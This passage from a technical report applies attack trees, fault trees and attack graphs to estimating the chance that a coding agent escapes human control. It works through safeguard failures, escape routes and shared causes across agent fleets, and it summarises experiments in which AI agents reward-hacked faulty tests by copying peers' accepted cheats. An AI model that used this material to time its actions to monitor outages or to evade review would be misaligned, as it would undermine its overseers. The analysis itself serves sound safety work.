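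$$I(e) = P(G \mid e) - P(G \mid \neg e)$$

For R1, the compute branch has a probability of 1 if the source is available and 0.145 if it is not, so the importance is $0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times (1 - 0.145) \approx 0.0051$. The same calculation for every leaf gives the third column below. The last column shows how much of the risk would disappear if the leaf became impossible.

| Leaf | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Share of $P(G)$ removed |
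|---|---|---|---|
| M: the agent's goal | 0.10 | 0.0190 | 100% |
| S2: human review fails | 0.20 | 0.0095 | 100% |
| S1: monitoring fails | 0.30 | 0.0063 | 100% |
| R1: assigned compute | 0.20 | 0.0051 | 54% |
| R2: paid compute | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 24% |
| R3: compute from a person | 0.05 | 0.0043 | 11% |

M ranks highest, with three times the importance of S1, but this does not mean the company should spend its money on M. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) points out that Birnbaum importance does not depend on an event's own failure rate. For a leaf directly under an AND gate, it equals $P(G)$ divided by the leaf's own probability, so the least likely leaf always ranks first. Human review outranks monitoring here only because it fails less often.

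The measure shows only how much $P(G)$ changes when one leaf's probability changes by a given amount. A one-point fall in M, from 10% to 9%, lowers $P(G)$ by 0.00019, while a one-point fall in S1 lowers it by 0.00006. But cutting M by one point may be far harder than cutting S1 by one point. If the company can halve any one of M, S1 and S2, the three leaves are equally important, because halving any of them halves $P(G)$.

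Different measures rank events differently, so an analyst has to choose one that suits the decision. Birnbaum importance is good for deciding which estimate to improve, since an error in a leaf's probability changes the root's probability by that error times the leaf's importance. On these figures, the estimate of M deserves the most care, and it also has the least evidence to support it. The last column is more useful for choosing which event to block.

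### Leaves with more than one parent

The gate-by-gate method can go wrong when one leaf contributes to two goals. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, give the example of an intruder who wants to get into an office. The intruder has to pass a turnstile, by distracting the guard for \$30 or forging a badge for \$100, and then get through a door, by using a forged badge or following an employee in for \$80. Gate by gate, the cheapest attack costs:

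$$\min(30, 100) + \min(100, 80) = 110$$

Yet a single forged badge opens both gates for \$100. The method misses this because it selects the guard at one gate and the employee at the other separately, before combining the two.

The answer of \$110 is right if the intruder needs a fresh badge for each barrier, and \$100 is right if one badge works for both. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat these as two legitimate readings of the tree that handle dependence differently. They show that the second reading requires the calculation to track combinations of barriers. Here it has to carry four costs up the tree: \$0 for neither barrier, \$30 for the turnstile alone, \$80 for the door alone and \$100 for both. The separate costs of \$30 and \$80 aren't enough. For an AI agent the second reading is usually the natural one, because a password or a copied file still works after its first use.

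Double counting does not affect some quantities. For example, the skill an attack requires is the highest skill that any of its steps requires, so counting a step twice does not change the result. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple method remains correct for measures of this kind. MATRA's low, moderate and high ratings are also measures of this kind.

Calculating probabilities separately for each branch can give the wrong result when branches share an event. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) gives the example of a small aircraft that crashes if both engines fail. Each engine fails if its rotor breaks, with a probability of 0.4, or if there is no fuel, with a probability of 0.3. Treated separately, each engine has a failure probability of $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.58$, and multiplying gives 0.34 for both. But the aircraft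 has one fuel tank, so an empty tank stops both engines at once, and the correct probability of a crash is 0.412.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's repair is to leave the shared event as a symbol until the calculation has passed the point where its branches meet. With $L$ for the empty tank, each engine fails with probability $0.4 + 0.6L$, and both fail with probability:

$$(0.4 + 0.6L)^2 = 0.16 + 0.48L + 0.36L^2$$

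Requiring the tank to be empty twice is the same as requiring it once, so $L^2 = L$ and the expression simplifies to $0.16 + 0.84L$. Substituting 0.3 for $L$ gives 0.412.

The more common repair is a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that asks about one leaf at a time and ends in "root reached" or "root not reached". Rauzy introduced it for fault trees in 1993. At each question the probability splits in two:

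$$P(f) = p_x \, P(f \mid x = 1) + (1 - p_x) \, P(f \mid x = 0)$$

For the aircraft, the easiest first question is whether the fuel tank is empty. If it is, the aircraft crashes. If not, the aircraft crashes only if both rotors break, which has a probability of 0.16. The total is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.16 = 0.412$. Each leaf appears at most once on any path through the diagram, so the calculation cannot count it twice. The coding agent's tree has no leaf with two parents, and its diagram needs only six questions, one for each leaf.

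### How hard the calculation is

On a true tree, the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Budde and Stoelinga proved that finding a smallest successful attack is NP-hard when leaves are shared, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proved the same for calculating the probability of the root. A decision diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree it came from. Its size depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is also NP-hard.

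In practice, the calculation is usually much faster than these worst-case results suggest. Basgöze and colleagues ran their software on 215 fault trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events, and it calculated the probability of the top event within a second for most of them. On large trees, a competing program produced diagrams less than a tenth of the size, apparently mainly because it put the questions in a slightly different order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also showed that the time stays proportional to the size of the tree as long as the number of leaves and gates with several parents is limited. Analysts can also save time by separately solving any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its own top item.

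Sequential gates are harder to analyse because an ordinary decision diagram ignores the order in which steps happen. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues still listed the combination of sequential gates and shared leaves as an open problem. Computing time is unlikely to limit the analysis of an AI agent's options, though. Existing software can easily handle a tree with a few hundred leaves, but it is harder to know which leaves depend on each other.

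### Cost against damage

A single number for the root also leaves out the harm an adversary does on the way there. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who wants to stop a factory. The attacker can launch a cyberattack, which costs 1 unit, or force a door, which costs 2, and plant a bomb that destroys the production robot, which costs 3. Stopping production does \$200,000 of damage, destroying the robot adds \$100,000, and forcing the door adds \$10,000.

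There are eight combinations of the three steps, and most are poor value. The Pareto front is what remains after removing every attack for which another does at least as much damage at no greater cost:

| Attack | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | \$0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | \$200,000 |
| Cyberattack and forced door | 3 | \$210,000 |
| Forced door and bomb | 5 | \$310,000 |

The defender can read off the most damage an attacker could do with a given budget. With 2 units, that is \$200,000, and a fifth unit adds far more damage than a fourth. A calculation of the cheapest successful attack would have found only the cyberattack.

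Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga count damage at every level of the tree, including damage from attacks that never reach the root. For example, someone who blows up a cash machine but fails to get the money has still destroyed the machine. Similarly, if the coding agent obtains money without permission but is stopped before it buys any compute, it has not reached $G$. Scoring only the root would count that month as a success for the safeguards, even though the money may be gone.

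The front changes once steps can fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga assign success probabilities of 0.2 to the cyberattack, 0.9 to the door and 0.4 to the bomb. The expected damage is then about \$40,000 for the cyberattack alone and \$117,000 for the door and the bomb. Doing all three, at a cost of 6 units, raises it to about \$143,000. The sixth unit added no damage when every step was certain to succeed, but it now gives the adversary a second chance if other steps fail. An adversary that expects some failures therefore has a reason to try several branches at once.

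These calculations can be slow. The basic problem is NP-complete even on true trees, and the front can be exponentially long. In experiments on true trees, a method that also records whether each intermediate goal has been reached cut the time from several hours to less than a tenth of a second. For trees with shared leaves, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga use integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, but they leave open the case with both shared leaves and uncertain steps.

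A Pareto front can also include the defender's spending. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) assigns separate values to the attacker and the defender, finds the attacker's best result against each set of defences, and keeps only the pairs of values that no other pair beats.

The harder question for loss of control is what "cost" should mean. For a burglar, it is money, time or the risk of prison. An AI agent may have plenty of time and no fear of prison, and its scarcest resource may be the number of suspicious actions it can take before someone notices. A Pareto front that measures cost in dollars would then rank the agent's options badly.

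### Safeguards that fail together

Every probability so far for the coding agent assumes independence, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga call a standard assumption. Suppose instead that the monitor and the human reviewers both work from the same record of the agent's activity, and that with a probability of 0.1 the record is incomplete and both safeguards fail. Their individual failure rates are still 30% for monitoring and 20% for review.

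Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's advice for such cases is to put the shared cause into the tree as a leaf of its own. Call it C. Monitoring now fails if C happens or if the monitor fails for its own reasons, and likewise for review. To keep the overall rates at 0.3 and 0.2, the rates with a complete record have to be $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.222$ for monitoring and $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$ for review. The chance that both fail is then:

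$$P(S_1 \land S_2) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222 \times 0.111 \approx 0.122$$

Under independence it was 0.06, so $P(G)$ doubles to about 0.0039 even though the estimate for each safeguard is unchanged. An audit that tested the monitor and the reviewers separately would not detect this increase.

The shared cause also changes what is worth fixing. Guaranteeing a complete record would cut $P(G)$ by about 80%, to 0.0008. Removing all of the monitor's own faults would cut it by only 18%, because the monitor would still fail whenever the record is incomplete. The shared cause also creates shorter minimal attacks, since M, one source of compute and C are now enough.

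Given only the two failure rates, the chance of a joint failure could be anything from 0, if one safeguard always works when the other fails, to 0.2, if monitoring fails every time review does. With the other leaves unchanged, $P(G)$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0063. Assuming independence gives one value in that range, which is probably too low for safeguards that use the same data, staff or AI model. Safeguards failed together in the agent incidents of July 2026.

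Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades by counting. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the method that US risk assessments use. For a group of $m$ redundant components, such as backup pumps, the alpha factor $\alpha_k$ is the share of failure events in which exactly $k$ of them fail from the same cause:

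$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of events that disabled $k$ components. An average over all causes can hide the ones that matter most. For one type of pump failure, the estimate of $\alpha_2$ is 1.1% overall but 3.5% for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two situations that people often confuse. In the first, redundant parts fail for the same reason, as when two identical pumps both clog. Alpha factors are meant for this situation. In the second, one failure disables several systems that rely on the failed part, and the analyst should draw the connection explicitly. The incomplete activity record is an example of the second. Two monitors built on the same AI model would be closer to the first, since the same input might fool both, and their developer would need something like an alpha factor.

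The rate of common-cause failures would be hard to estimate for AI agents because developers have no database of them. The US nuclear industry has one, but its data are becoming sparse. It recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001, or 32.8 a year, but only 13 in 2017–2020, or 3.3 a year. Ma and colleagues consider this one of the biggest problems for future estimates, because good plants produce too few failures to learn from.

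### Many copies of one model

Dependence between safeguards makes a single run of the agent riskier than it looks. Dependence between runs can have the opposite effect on the headline number. If the company runs the coding agent 1,000 times and every leaf is independent from run to run, the chance that at least one run reaches $G$ is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0019)^{1000} \approx 0.85$$

But M is a shared cause for all copies of a model, so the figure of 0.1 describes uncertainty about the model, not a lottery that starts afresh with each run. With M shared and the other leaves still independent, the chance becomes:

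$$0.1 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.019)^{1000}\right) \approx 0.1$$

The gap opens as the number of runs grows:

| Runs | Everything independent | M shared by all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The average number of runs that reach $G$ is the same in both cases, about 1.9 in 1,000, so the right-hand column is not reassuring. Under independence, the company would usually see a few isolated escapes. With M shared, it has a 90% chance of seeing none and a 10% chance of seeing about 19. Nineteen agents outside anyone's control at the same time could do much more than 19 times the harm of one, especially if they can work together. Under independence, a long period without incidents suggests that each run is safe. With M shared, it is evidence about the model itself, and no longer applies once the company switches to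 a new one.

M may not be the only leaf whose outcome carries over from run to run. A monitor that misses a certain kind of behaviour once may miss it every time. If M, S1 and S2 are all fixed across runs, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is 0.006. If the sources of compute are fixed as well, it is the original 0.0019. The same six leaf estimates can therefore give anything from 0.0019 to 0.85. Anyone who publishes a probability for a fleet of agents should state which leaves they assume the runs share, because that assumption can affect the result more than the leaf estimates do.

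### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Copies of a model can also depend on each other by influencing one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means passing an automated check by cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and an explicit rule against writing code to fit the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

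Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. These two rates would be the same if the agents were independent.

Because these teams ran live, the cheating could have come from problems that would lead any agent to cheat. Vaid controlled for this in other experiments by planting the file's contents and changing only the number of accepted cheats in it. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. The first model's starting rate was high because telling lone agents that code which passes the visible tests gets accepted was enough to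 make 30 of 68 cheat.

The coding agent's tree counts a safeguard that stops an agent as a success and ends the branch there. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated anyway. These results suggest that a blocked attempt can still make the next agent's attempt more likely if that agent can see it.

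Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% after three rounds.

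The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the gap nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

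Cheating on a broken test is also very different from wanting to escape control, so none of these percentages can be used as an estimate of M. The experiments do, however, give reason to doubt calculations that multiply agents' probabilities as if they were independent. If an attack requires two agents to break a rule, and each does so 4% of the time when its teammates are honest, the chance that both break it is 0.16% if they act independently. If the second agent sees the first one's violation and follows it 94% of the time, the chance is about 3.8%, more than 20 times higher.

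An analyst can represent some of this in a tree by adding a shared leaf for "a violation is visible to the other agents" and estimating the later steps with and without it. This works for one round. In the networks, however, each new cheat made further cheats more likely, and those exposed more agents to cheating. A tree can't represent this feedback because it has no loops.

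## Attack graphs and adversaries that respond

Each step an agent completes can change what it can do next, because it may gain a password, lose a permission or alert a reviewer. An attack tree shows which steps an attack needs and sometimes their order, but it doesn't track how each step changes the situation. It also can't represent an operator revoking a permission partway through the attack, or the agent then trying another route. Attack graphs can include both responses, although the graphs that are easiest to calculate leave them out.

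### Mapping an attack state by state

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed attack graphs for computer networks because fault trees could not model repeated attempts, timing, access controls, or an intruder who returns to an earlier machine with more privileges.

Each node in their graph is a stage of an attack. It records which machines the intruder has reached, with what level of access, and what the intruder has changed so far. Each edge is a single action, either by the intruder or by someone who helps unwittingly. The graph requires three inputs:

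- **Attack templates** describe general kinds of step and the conditions each one requires.
- **A configuration file** describes the network, including its machines, software and connections.
- **An attacker profile** lists what the attacker has at the start, such as tools, skill or physical access.

A program can build the graph backwards from the goal. It finds every template that ends in the goal, fills in the machines that meet the template's conditions, and repeats the search from each new node until it reaches the attacker's starting position. It can also build the graph forwards to find everything an attacker could reach. Because a step can change the network or the attacker's abilities, each node stores its own changes to the configuration file and the attacker's profile.

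If each edge has a cost, the cheapest attack is the shortest path through the graph. The same method finds the likeliest attack if the steps are independent, because the path with the highest product of probabilities also has the lowest sum of negative logarithms:

$$\max \prod_i p_i \iff \min \sum_i (-\log p_i)$$

Phillips and Swiler advised against relying on a single shortest path, because the edge weights would be rough estimates. They preferred to collect all the paths nearly as short as the shortest and look for edges that many of them share. They had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

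Sheyner and Wing (2004), in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, did generate graphs automatically, using model checking, a technique that searches all the possible runs of a system for those that break a stated rule. The rule might be that an intruder never gets full access to the database machine. If $L(M)$ is the set of all runs of a model $M$ and $P$ is the set of runs that obey the rule, the attack graph is what remains:

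$$\text{attack graph} = L(M) \setminus P$$

The method misses no attack that the model allows, but it cannot find one that depends on an action nobody put in the model.

In the larger example, the graph had 362 states. Removing one of the intruder's ways to steal a login reduced it to 213, and removing another action reduced it to 66. A separate algorithm found one action whose removal would block every attack. For a smaller version of the network, the graph showed that an intruder could reach the database without setting off the alarm.

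Sheyner and Wing's definition includes the defender as a party with its own actions, but in their network model the defender can only raise an alarm. They left out actions to stop an attack in progress or repair the damage because these would have made the model more complex.

Early attack graphs could become very large even for small networks. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, ran Sheyner's software on a network of 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Each node describes the state of the whole network, so every additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of nodes, and twenty facts allow more than a million.

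### How MulVAL builds a graph

Ou and colleagues avoided this growth by making each node a single fact, such as "the attacker can run programs on the web server". Their tool builds on MulVAL, a program that reasons about network security from facts and rules. Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, list its four inputs as known vulnerabilities, the state of the network, the security policy, and the rules. One of the rules says that an attacker who can run programs on machine $H_1$ can reach any machine $H_2$ to which $H_1$ may connect:

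$$\text{runs}(H_1) \land \text{connects}(H_1, H_2) \Rightarrow \text{reaches}(H_2)$$

The reasoning engine applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats this until there are no new conclusions. It also records each rule application. A second program turns these records into a graph, with an AND node for each application and an OR node for each conclusion that can be reached in several ways. Ou and colleagues describe the graph as a special case of Schneier's attack tree, with links between branches that share a fact.

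The rule above can apply in more ways than any other, once for each pair of machines, so the graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. In tests, an ordinary computer of the time could handle a simulated network of 1,000 machines, all connected to each other. The graph shows why an attack is possible, but it no longer records the state of the whole network at each moment.

MulVAL became a common research tool. By 2022, Tayouri and colleagues had found 938 publications that mention it, 38 of which added rules. A graph generated quickly can still be inaccurate, so Sommestad and Sandström tested how useful MulVAL is in practice, using data from a vulnerability scanner.

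### The assumption that nothing is lost

MulVAL's speed depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an adversary never loses what it has gained. Tayouri and colleagues trace its use in attack graphs to a 2002 paper by Ammann and others. If an agent could hold any combination of 20 permissions, there would be about a million combinations to examine. If it never loses a permission, it can gain each one only once, so the analysis can stop after at most 20 gains. The order of the gains doesn't matter, because an early gain cannot prevent a later one.

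Ou and colleagues argue that the monotonicity assumption does little harm in analysing computer networks. Even when an attack involves losing something temporarily, its root cause is almost always a configuration fault, which still appears in a monotonic graph.

For an AI agent, the assumption leaves out much of what the defender does. Operators can revoke a password, cut a budget or shut the agent down. Some proposed systems would also make permissions lapse when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes making an agent's authority depend on continuing evidence that it is safe to act. For example, a trading agent's authority might depend partly on a monitor of market conditions, so the agent could lose it even if its model, tools and passwords stayed the same.

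Other rules force an agent to give something up. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent either read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. A monotonic graph assumes that an agent never loses a permission it has gained, so it would show the agent holding both permissions and include a leak that the policy prevents.

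This kind of error usually makes the graph overstate the risk, since it includes attacks that cannot happen and omits none that can. But the graph can miss an attack when losing something opens a new route. For example, restarting an agent after a shutdown might restore a permission that staff had revoked, and a graph without shutdowns would miss that route.

### A permission gained and lost

A small example shows how much the assumption can change a probability. Suppose the coding agent can be in four states, and moves between them once a day with these invented probabilities:

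| State today | State tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Normal permissions | 20% extra permission, 80% no change |
| Extra permission | 50% back to normal permissions, 10% outside control, 10% shut down, 30% no change |
| Outside control | No change |
| Shut down | No change |

Let $h_N$ be the chance that an agent with normal permissions eventually gets outside control, and $h_E$ the same chance for an agent with the extra permission. An agent with normal permissions always gets the extra one sooner or later, so $h_N = h_E$. From there:

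$$h_E = 0.1 + 0.5\,h_N + 0.3\,h_E$$

The solution is 0.5. Changing what the defender does gives the following results, with any probability that is removed added to "no change":

| Defender's response | Outside control within 30 days | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in a monotonic graph | 92% | 100% |
| Shutdown only | 49% | 50% |
| Shutdown and revocation | 37% | 50% |
| Same, but half of revocations become shutdowns | 22% | 22% |

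Revoking the permission delays the agent but doesn't change the eventual result, because the agent goes back to the start and tries again. That result depends only on whether escape or shutdown comes first. Shutting the agent down after some revocations therefore helps much more than revocation alone. If staff restarted the agent after every shutdown, the eventual chance of escape would return to 100%.

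An attack tree with a leaf for "the operator does not revoke the permission" would not capture this, because it treats a revocation as the end of the attempt. The four-state graph is also too simple, since it gives the tenth attempt the same chance of success as the first. Phillips and Swiler suggested simulating an attacker who abandons a difficult route, tries another, and changes its estimates of success as it learns. A graph that records what the agent learns from each attempt needs more states, so its size becomes a problem again.

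### Bayesian attack graphs and cycles

A Bayesian attack graph gives each node a probability that depends on which of the preceding nodes the attacker has reached. Tayouri and colleagues credit the first one to Liu and Man in 2005. An analyst can use a Bayesian attack graph to predict an attack, with the same AND and OR calculations as on an attack tree, and update the prediction when new evidence arrives.

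Suppose there is a 5% chance that the coding agent has an extra permission. An alarm sounds 80% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the agent has the permission rises to:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

If the next step succeeds half the time for an agent with that permission, the probability of that step rises from 2.5% to 15%. An operator could use that figure to decide whether to stop the agent immediately, but the estimate is for one moment and does not include the operator's decision.

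Most methods for calculating probabilities in these graphs fail if the graph contains a cycle. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an intruder on an office computer can take over the web server, and an intruder on the web server can take over an office computer. The usual calculation can't start because each probability depends on the other.

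Earlier methods removed edges to break cycles, on the grounds that an attacker gains nothing by going back. But an intruder who enters through the web server needs the edge to the office computer, and one who enters through the office computer needs the opposite edge. Deleting either could remove a real attack, and it also makes the graph confusing to check by hand. Matthews and colleagues handle cycles during the calculation and leave the graph intact. Their method works on graphs of 15,000 nodes, enough for at least 750 machines with five vulnerabilities each.

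This solves the problem of cycles like the one between the web server and the office computer, which exists because each can give access to the other, even if the intruder never loses access. To follow an agent that gains, loses and regains a permission, an analyst still needs a graph of states over time, like the four-state example.

### What a graph of an AI agent would need

Experience with ordinary networks suggests that people will supply only a little information by hand. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, found that system administrators would not allow tests of a tool that needed more. Their system imported vulnerabilities and firewall rules automatically, so users only had to describe how the parts of the network connect. They tried it on networks of up to 3,400 machines.

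In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to applications made of several AI agents. They added facts describing which agents receive users' requests, which tools each agent has, how agents pass information to each other, and which agents connect to the outside world. They applied it to a trip planner and an e-mail responder. They also started a database of language-model vulnerabilities because no standard one existed.

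In ATAG, the agents are the targets of an outside attacker. To model a misaligned agent, an analyst would have to make it the attacker and start it inside the system, with its normal tools and permissions. MulVAL already takes the attacker's location as a fact, so this change is easy. Writing rules for what such an agent could do next is harder. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) describes customising the rules as a continuing difficulty and uses a language model to draft them.

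Software can extract much of an agent's setup from program code. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds graphs that link each agent to its prompts, model, tools and memory, and searches them for places where text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. *Agentproof* (2026) checks, without running the agent, whether an approval step always comes before a sensitive tool. This check requires developers to have written out the agent's possible steps as a graph, so it can't be used on a coding agent that mostly decides its own next step.

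A map of permissions alone is not enough, because an agent can also act through other agents. For example, an agent with no permission to send money may be able to write a note that an agent with that permission will read. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) includes in an agent's effective autonomy everything it could bring about by influencing other agents through messages or shared resources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one of who has delegated authority to whom and one of where information comes from and where it can go.

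The graph also goes out of date while the agent works. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* points out that an agent can use an unchanged tool to create a new account or password, so a scan of the tool's settings would show no difference. *Agents as Software* (2026) likewise recommends checks during a run as well as before it. The inputs for the coding agent would then be roughly these:

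| Input | Likely source | Can software generate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, tools, prompts and memory | Program code | Mostly |
| Permissions and network connections | Configuration files and scans | Mostly |
| Accounts and passwords created during a run | Activity records | Only as they appear |
| Rules for what each kind of step requires and changes | Security experts and language models | Partly |
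| How quickly people review and respond | Staff and past incidents | No |
| What the agent can do and tends to do | Tests | No |

Software can generate the inputs that describe what the agent could reach. People would have to estimate how likely and how fast a response would be, and these two inputs accounted for most of the difference in the four-state example.

### Attack-defence trees and the cash machine

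A simpler way to include the defender is to add safeguards to an attack tree. In an attack-defence tree, a safeguard can counter an attack, and an attack can in turn counter the safeguard. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody opposes it, and the safeguard works with probability $d$, the result is:

$$p \times (1 - d)$$

Suppose the coding agent's attempt to start an unauthorised process would succeed half the time without a monitor, and a monitor stops 80% of such attempts. If the agent can disable the monitor a quarter of the time, the share of attempts stopped falls to $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, and the attempt succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If the agent could not disable the monitor, that probability would be 0.1.

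In *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, Fraile, Ford and colleagues tried the method on a cash machine in a petrol station. Two security specialists from industry and two academics worked on the tree for six days, after one of them had spent 10 days preparing documents and data. One branch of the tree covered 900 attacks.

The team started from a standard classification of cash-machine crime, which gave the tree a structure and helped them check for gaps. An early version joined physical and computer attacks with an AND gate because many real crimes involve both. When they listed the attacks this allowed, they found absurd ones, such as using explosives and malicious software on the same machine, so they changed the gate to OR.

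To check their numbers, the team compared calculated probabilities with crime data. For card skimming, in which criminals copy customers' cards, they estimated an 85% chance of installing the copying device and assumed that copying a card would then always work. They gave chip cards a 20% chance of preventing the crime and contactless cards 60%, which together leave $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The result was:

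$$0.85 \times 1 \times 0.32 = 0.272$$

Historical data and industry surveys suggested about 0.3, which is close to the tree's result. But the team's method was to revise the tree or its inputs whenever the two differed too much, so the match shows that their estimates are consistent with past data but is weak evidence that the tree would predict new crimes.

The team found the tree useful for explaining threats to people from different fields, and once it existed, they could test a new safeguard quickly. But adding safeguards was much harder than adding attacks. For example, a customer can block a stolen card, which limits the loss but doesn't prevent the theft, and the team never found a satisfactory place for this in the tree. Shutting down an agent after it has copied confidential data raises the same difficulty, because it prevents further harm but doesn't recover the data.

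Fraile and colleagues also found that the tree did not capture how attackers and the system change over time. The diagram includes the safeguards, but their probabilities stay fixed whatever the attacker does. An attack-defence tree can therefore show that an agent might disable a monitor, but not that the operator notices an hour later that the monitor has gone silent and the agent then has to hurry.

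### Choices are not random events

A more basic objection is that an intelligent adversary does not have a fixed probability of choosing each route. This objection became prominent in a dispute over terrorism. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the department's first assessment, from 2006, and found mathematical mistakes, unnecessarily complicated models and fundamental problems with how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour.

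Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism in 2010. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether they are for terrorism, earthquakes or machine failures.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can read risk assessments and respond to them. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker avoids the top two because they are probably well defended, the ranking is wrong because the attacker reacted to it. If an unsure attacker instead picks the top attack on the list, the ranking is right only because the attacker followed it, and a random list would have done just as well.

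Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn something the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either one to 200,000.

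A standard analysis predicts plan B and recommends defending against it heavily. That is right if the attacker has to guess. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether a plan will work. Brown and Cox's figures then give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
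| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work. Defending B heavily is the best choice in the first row but much worse than the alternative in the last. If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend limiting the worst possible loss, which here means defending both lightly.

By their own figures, full information raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, yet they describe the fully informed attacker as the lowest risk. Their reason is that an attacker who learns that both plans would fail does not attack. This lowers the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%, but every attempt then succeeds.

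Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that nobody can take account of knowledge they don't have. They also repeated Cox's 2008 argument that the formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence can rank risks in the wrong order because it leaves out correlations between its terms.

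The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful on half of all days, and its monitor is down on half of all days. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance per day of an unmonitored attempt. If the agent can tell when the monitor is down and acts only then, the true chance is 50%. For a second agent that makes attempts on 60% of days, and whose monitor is independently down on 60% of days, the chance is 36%. Multiplying would therefore rank the second agent as more dangerous than the first, even though its true risk is lower.

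Brown and Cox still accept that mathematical models such as decision trees and game trees can represent what an attacker may learn and how it would then choose. A decision tree assigns probabilities to random events and assumes that the chooser takes the option it prefers at each choice. A game tree does the same for two or more parties, each of which considers what the others may do.

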